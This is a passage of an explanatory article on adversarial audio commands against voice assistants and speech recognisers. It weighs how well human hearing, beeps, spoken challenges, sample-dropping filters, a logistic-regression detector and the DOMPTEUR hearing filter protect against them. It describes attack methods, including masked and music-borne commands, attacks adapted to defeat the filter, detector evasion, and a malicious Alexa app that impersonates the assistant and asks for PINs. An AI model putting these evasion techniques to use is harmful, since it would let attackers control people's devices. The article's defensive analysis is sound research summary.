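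Some of this behaviour depends on training. Seth and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni with written questions that took unlikely sounds for granted. Training it on examples of good and bad answers cut its error rate on these questions from 69% to 39%. Asking it to think step by step raised the rate to 83%.

Priming made people better at detecting sine-wave speech, not just more willing to report it. Seth and colleagues' main test can't show whether suggestion ever helps a model in this way, because the sounds in the questions were always absent. Some would have to be present but faint. The team also didn't ask people the same questions, and many people might have guessed a distance for the seagulls too.

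A better comparison would give people and audio-language models the same adversarial clips, along with plain hiss, and ask whether each clip contains a certain phrase. Half the time the phrase would be the wrong one. Both would answer once before learning which phrases to expect and once after. If knowing the phrases helped people pick out the real ones but only made the models say "yes" more often, people and models would be responding to that knowledge differently.

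## What human hearing is worth as a protection

Lepori and Firestone found that listeners who couldn't write down a command could often tell that it was English. They conclude that "humans may well know that they are being attacked", even without knowing what the attacker wants, but they limit this claim to the kind of command they tested and to some circumstances. A phone's owner who suspected an attack could then watch the phone or switch it off.

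To stop an attack by hearing it, the owner has to be close enough to hear the sound, pay attention to it, find it suspicious, connect it with the device, and act before the command does its damage. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, the owner would stop only about a third of attacks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### From hearing to acting

Participants in a listening test are there to hear the clip, but an attacker can wait until the owner is out or asleep. For *Shouting Through Letterboxes*, McCarthy, Gaster and Legg surveyed 40 adults, about three-quarters of whom owned a voice assistant. About 58% said they didn't mute the microphone when they weren't using it. Some kept the assistant in a hallway, where it could pick up a voice from the letterbox. The sample included computer-security students and friends of the researchers, so other owners may well take less care. When an audio-language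 model collects recordings by itself, there may be no person listening.

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) tested what people hear and do in three homes with an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the assistant Alexa. Their attack makes the Echo play ordinary computer-generated speech, rather than adversarial speech, through its own loudspeaker and then carry out the commands it hears. Everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the commands. So did people in the next room, except for one person behind a closed door who thought someone was talking outside the window. Nobody further away could make anything out. The published percentages suggest that only about six people took part. The commands were also clear speech, and an adversarial command that sounds like a hiss would presumably attract less notice.

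Paying attention was also easier in the 2022 experiments than it would be at home. Listeners started each clip themselves, had nothing else to do, and could usually replay it. *PhantomSound* (2023) came a little closer to daily life by asking 20 volunteers to pretend to be talking to their voice assistants while an attack sound played at one of four distances. Most people heard it at short range, but fewer than half thought it was abnormal. Unlike someone making dinner, the volunteers also knew they were in an experiment about sounds.

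Equipment can also affect what people hear. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a test in which people classified attack clips mixed with ordinary songs. Over loudspeakers, they called 72% of the attack clips noisy, 15% background speech and 13% normal. They recognised under 4% of the commands, even after listening again and trying to write them down. Their transcriptions had a word error rate of 94% over loudspeakers and 72% over headphones. Online listeners with good headphones may therefore hear more than a device's owner would from across a room.

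Lepori and Firestone's listeners also had a reason to be suspicious, because the instructions said that half of the clips contained hidden English. A speaker's owner, by contrast, is used to odd noises that mean nothing. In one test in the Echo homes, Esposito and colleagues secretly connected their own device to the speaker, which announced the connection aloud. Half of the people worked out what had happened, but nobody thought it was malicious. One person asked Alexa what had happened and got no useful answer.

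The researchers then had people use an Echo that was already running a malicious app, which intercepted their requests and answered in Alexa's place. Everyone noticed that the replies were slow and sometimes wrong, and thought a bug was the cause. One person also saw a blinking light and restarted the device to be safe. The others carried on until the researchers stopped the test, and the app intercepted all 41 requests. People could tell that something was wrong, but assistants malfunction so often that an attack was not the obvious explanation.

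An owner who becomes suspicious on hearing a command may still be too late to stop it. The white-box command that the 2016 team played through a loudspeaker lasted about a second. Whether the owner can undo the effect afterwards depends on the command. Amazon emails customers about purchases, so they can cancel an unwanted order, but they can't take back a message that someone has read.

Phone owners have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They know what kinds of command a phone accepts, and they may see the screen light up right after the noise. If an attacker plays the same hiss every day, owners also get several chances to connect it with the phone's response. These advantages support Lepori and Firestone's view that people might notice some attacks, but they come mostly from what the device does rather than from people's ability to hear speech in the sound.

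### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose an owner listens to every strange noise and decides whether it contains speech, as accurately as the listeners who judged single clips in Experiment 2. They said "speech" for 63.0% of the adversarial clips and 38.5% of the reversed ones. Suppose also that one strange noise in a thousand is an attack. (This rate is invented for the example, and the real one is probably much lower.) Out of 100,000 strange noises, the owner would get these results:

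| | Attacks | Other noises |
|---|---|---|
| Owner says "speech" | 63 | 38,462 |
| Owner says "not speech" | 37 | 61,438 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The owner says "speech" 38,525 times and is right about 63 of them. The probability of an attack, given that the owner said "speech", is

63 / (63 + 38,462) ≈ 0.0016

A "yes" therefore raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.16%, which means about 610 alarms for each attack the owner catches. If checking the phone takes two seconds, the owner spends about 20 minutes checking for each attack caught. That would be worthwhile to prevent a serious theft, but few people would keep checking after the first few dozen false alarms.

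The false-alarm rate for everyday noises is probably much lower than 38.5%. The reversed clips were made from adversarial speech, so they sounded far more like speech than a fridge or a passing lorry does. Listeners also expected to hear English. If an owner heard speech in only 1% of ordinary noises and still caught 63% of attacks, hearing speech in a noise would raise the probability that it was an attack to about 6%.

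But an owner could also have fewer false alarms by being more cautious, and would then miss more attacks. With the same sensitivity as in Experiment 2 (a d′ of 0.62), an owner who said "speech" for 1% of other noises would catch only about 4% of attacks. When that owner did say "speech", the probability of an attack would be about 0.4%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how different adversarial speech sounds from household noise, and the 2022 experiments did not compare the two.

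Whether the device responds is a much better clue. In 2016, phones correctly recognised 60% of the mangled commands. Suppose that a phone also wakes by mistake after one ordinary noise in 10,000, which is another invented figure. Of the same 100,000 noises, about 60 attacks and ten harmless noises would wake it. An owner who suspected an attack whenever a strange noise woke the phone would be right about 86% of the time, even without hearing any speech in the noise.

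### Beeps, lights and spoken challenges

A device can make this clue harder to miss by beeping, vibrating or flashing a light whenever it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues considered all three in 2016. These signals are cheap, and they needn't be annoying because people give voice commands infrequently.

An attacker could try to hide the beep under a loud noise, but the noise might startle the owner. Cancelling the beep by playing the same tone half a cycle out of step is possible in principle, but Carlini and colleagues found it nearly impossible, even in a model that made the attacker's job much too easy. A rough calculation shows one difficulty. A 1,000 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres. If the two sounds cancel perfectly at one point, a change of 3.4 centimetres in the difference between their path lengths shifts them a tenth of a cycle. About 62% of the beep's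 amplitude then remains, so it sounds only slightly quieter.

The more serious problem is that people get used to such signals. Carlini and colleagues pointed to many studies in which users ignored security warnings, and expected the same with beeps. People may also not understand what a signal means. When Esposito and colleagues surveyed 18 Echo users, only about 27% knew that a green light meant a call was in progress. An attacker could use such a call to listen to the room.

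A device can instead wait for the owner to confirm a command aloud. If the owner says nothing, the device does not carry out the command, so the protection no longer depends on the owner noticing anything. It fails if the right answer is always the same, because an attacker can add a hidden "yes" to the clip. Esposito and colleagues did much the same with ordinary speech. The Echo sometimes repeated the name of an appliance to check it, and a "yes" about six seconds after the command was enough to confirm it.

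A random challenge is harder to answer, because a clip recorded in advance can't contain the right reply. An attacker would need a device nearby that could hear the question and respond. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a computer could do this with audio CAPTCHAs, recordings of distorted letters or digits that are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. They took 50 challenges from Google's service and 50 from another company's, cut them into pieces and sent them to Google's recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of Google's challenges and more than half of the other company's. People find these recordings hard too, and Google accepted answers that were nearly right. Recognisers have improved since then, which will have weakened the defence.

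As of 2022, Alexa required a spoken PIN for some sensitive actions, but Esposito and colleagues point out that their malicious app could ask the user for the PIN in Alexa's voice. Amazon may have changed these checks since.

Many assistants can also learn to recognise their owner's voice, but about 55% of the people surveyed by McCarthy and colleagues hadn't trained theirs to do so. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker with recordings of the owner might be able to build a hidden command that also passed the voice check, though they did not try it.

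### Detectors that need no listener

Carlini and colleagues were more hopeful about defences that don't depend on a person hearing the command. The simplest was a filter that randomly deletes some of a recording's samples, the numbers that represent the sound, before the recogniser receives it. Mangled commands are already close to the point where a recogniser fails, so a little extra damage should affect them more than ordinary speech. Deleting 8% of the samples cut the share of mangled sentences that Google transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by only about 1%. Deleting 20% cut the share to 7%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary speech by 14%, which was probably more than users would accept.

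They also trained a detector to tell mangled commands from ordinary recordings. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements of a sound and turns the total into a probability. The detector caught 99.8% of the mangled commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the ordinary ones. If one command in a thousand were an attack, about a third of the commands it rejected would be attacks, compared with about one in 610 for the owner in the example.

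The 99.8% applies to commands from the same program and the same set of speech recordings as the training examples. The detector caught only about 69% of 51 white-box commands that were not in its training data, though it still wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of recordings from a separate collection of English accents. None of these attackers had tried to evade the detector, and Carlini and colleagues warned that someone might. In later work, including *HVAC* by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), researchers evaded detectors of this kind.

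### Making the attack audible

Masked attacks put the added sound where the original recording covers it. To counter this, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) designed DOMPTEUR, a system that removes what people can't hear before the recogniser processes a recording. They expected that attackers would always find some way to fool a recogniser, so they aimed to make successful attacks audible.

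They started with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, and changed it as follows:

1. Measure the strength S(n, k) of the sound in each short stretch of time n and at each frequency k.
2. Calculate the hearing threshold H(n, k) at the same point, allowing for masking by other sounds.
3. Delete every part for which S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ.
4. Delete everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information.
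5. Train the recogniser from scratch on speech filtered in this way.

The margin Φ, in decibels, sets how much the filter removes. At 0, it removes only what the model of hearing treats as inaudible. A higher margin also removes faint sounds that people can hear. For example, if the hearing threshold is 30 decibels, the filter keeps a sound at 35 decibels with a margin of 3 but removes it with a margin of 6.

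The loss of accuracy is small at first. On 333 sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, ordinary Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong. Removing only the very low and very high frequencies reduced the error rate slightly, to 5.55%. Also applying the hearing filter raised it to 6.10% at a margin of 0 and 7.83% at a margin of 14, the latter about two more errors per hundred words than ordinary Kaldi.

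Retraining was an important part of the method. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave filtered speech to ordinary Kaldi, its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, evidently because it had been using parts of the sound that people can't hear. The retrained system did almost as well on unfiltered speech (6.33%) as on filtered speech (6.10%), so it had largely learned not to rely on those parts.

They then attacked their own system with full knowledge of how it worked, trying to make it transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". An existing masked attack failed every time because the filter removed what it had added. They then adapted the attack to the filter. The table shows the best results. The signal-to-noise ratio is averaged over 16-millisecond segments, and the last column is a rough conversion of it.

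| System under attack | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio, decibels | Added power, compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 | 13% |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 | 26% |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 | 46% |
| Dompteur, margin 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 | 3 times |
| Dompteur, margin 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 | 36 times |
| Dompteur, margin 14 | 0 of 50 | none | none |

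Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. That figure compares the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack on Dompteur at a margin of 12, where only two attacks worked. At a margin of 0, which hardly affects accuracy, every attack worked and the difference was about 5 decibels. High margins therefore protect mainly by making attacks fail, and much less by forcing attackers to add noise that someone might notice. The researchers recommend a margin of at least 12 against an attacker this well informed, but expect a lower one to be enough when the attacker has to play the sound through a loudspeaker.

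The low margin gave even less protection against attacks that used music. All 50 of these attacks succeeded at a margin of 0, and the added sound was slightly quieter, relative to the music, than in attacks on ordinary Kaldi without masking. At this setting, Dompteur would probably also give little protection against the noise-like commands of 2016, because people can already hear them.

### Audible changes and unnoticed attacks

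Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether listeners could hear the attacks on Dompteur. The test used two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Following a standard method for judging sound quality, participants compared six versions of each recording with the original and rated each version from 0 to 100. The versions were an unlabelled copy of the original, a deliberately noisy version, a masked attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12.

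The version people heard explained about 76% of the variation in their ratings, and the researchers concluded that attacks on Dompteur are clearly noticeable. But that figure covers all six versions, including the original and the deliberately noisy one. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't tell those two apart, so some of the effect was guaranteed. The figure doesn't show how much worse the attacks at a margin of 0 sounded than the masked attacks on Kaldi.

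People in this test could compare each version with the original, and they only had to judge sound quality, not whether a sound was suspicious or had anything to do with a phone. A phone's owner hears the recording once, without the original, and may mistake added noise for a poor recording or a bad connection. Hearing an attack therefore doesn't in itself give the owner a reason to treat it as a threat.

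Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a more ambitious goal to future work, which is to force an attacker to change a recording so much that people hear the command itself. An owner who heard "unlock the front door" in a song would find it suspicious without any training, and would know what to check. The commands in the Echo homes were already this clear, but that would have helped only people in the same room or the next one.
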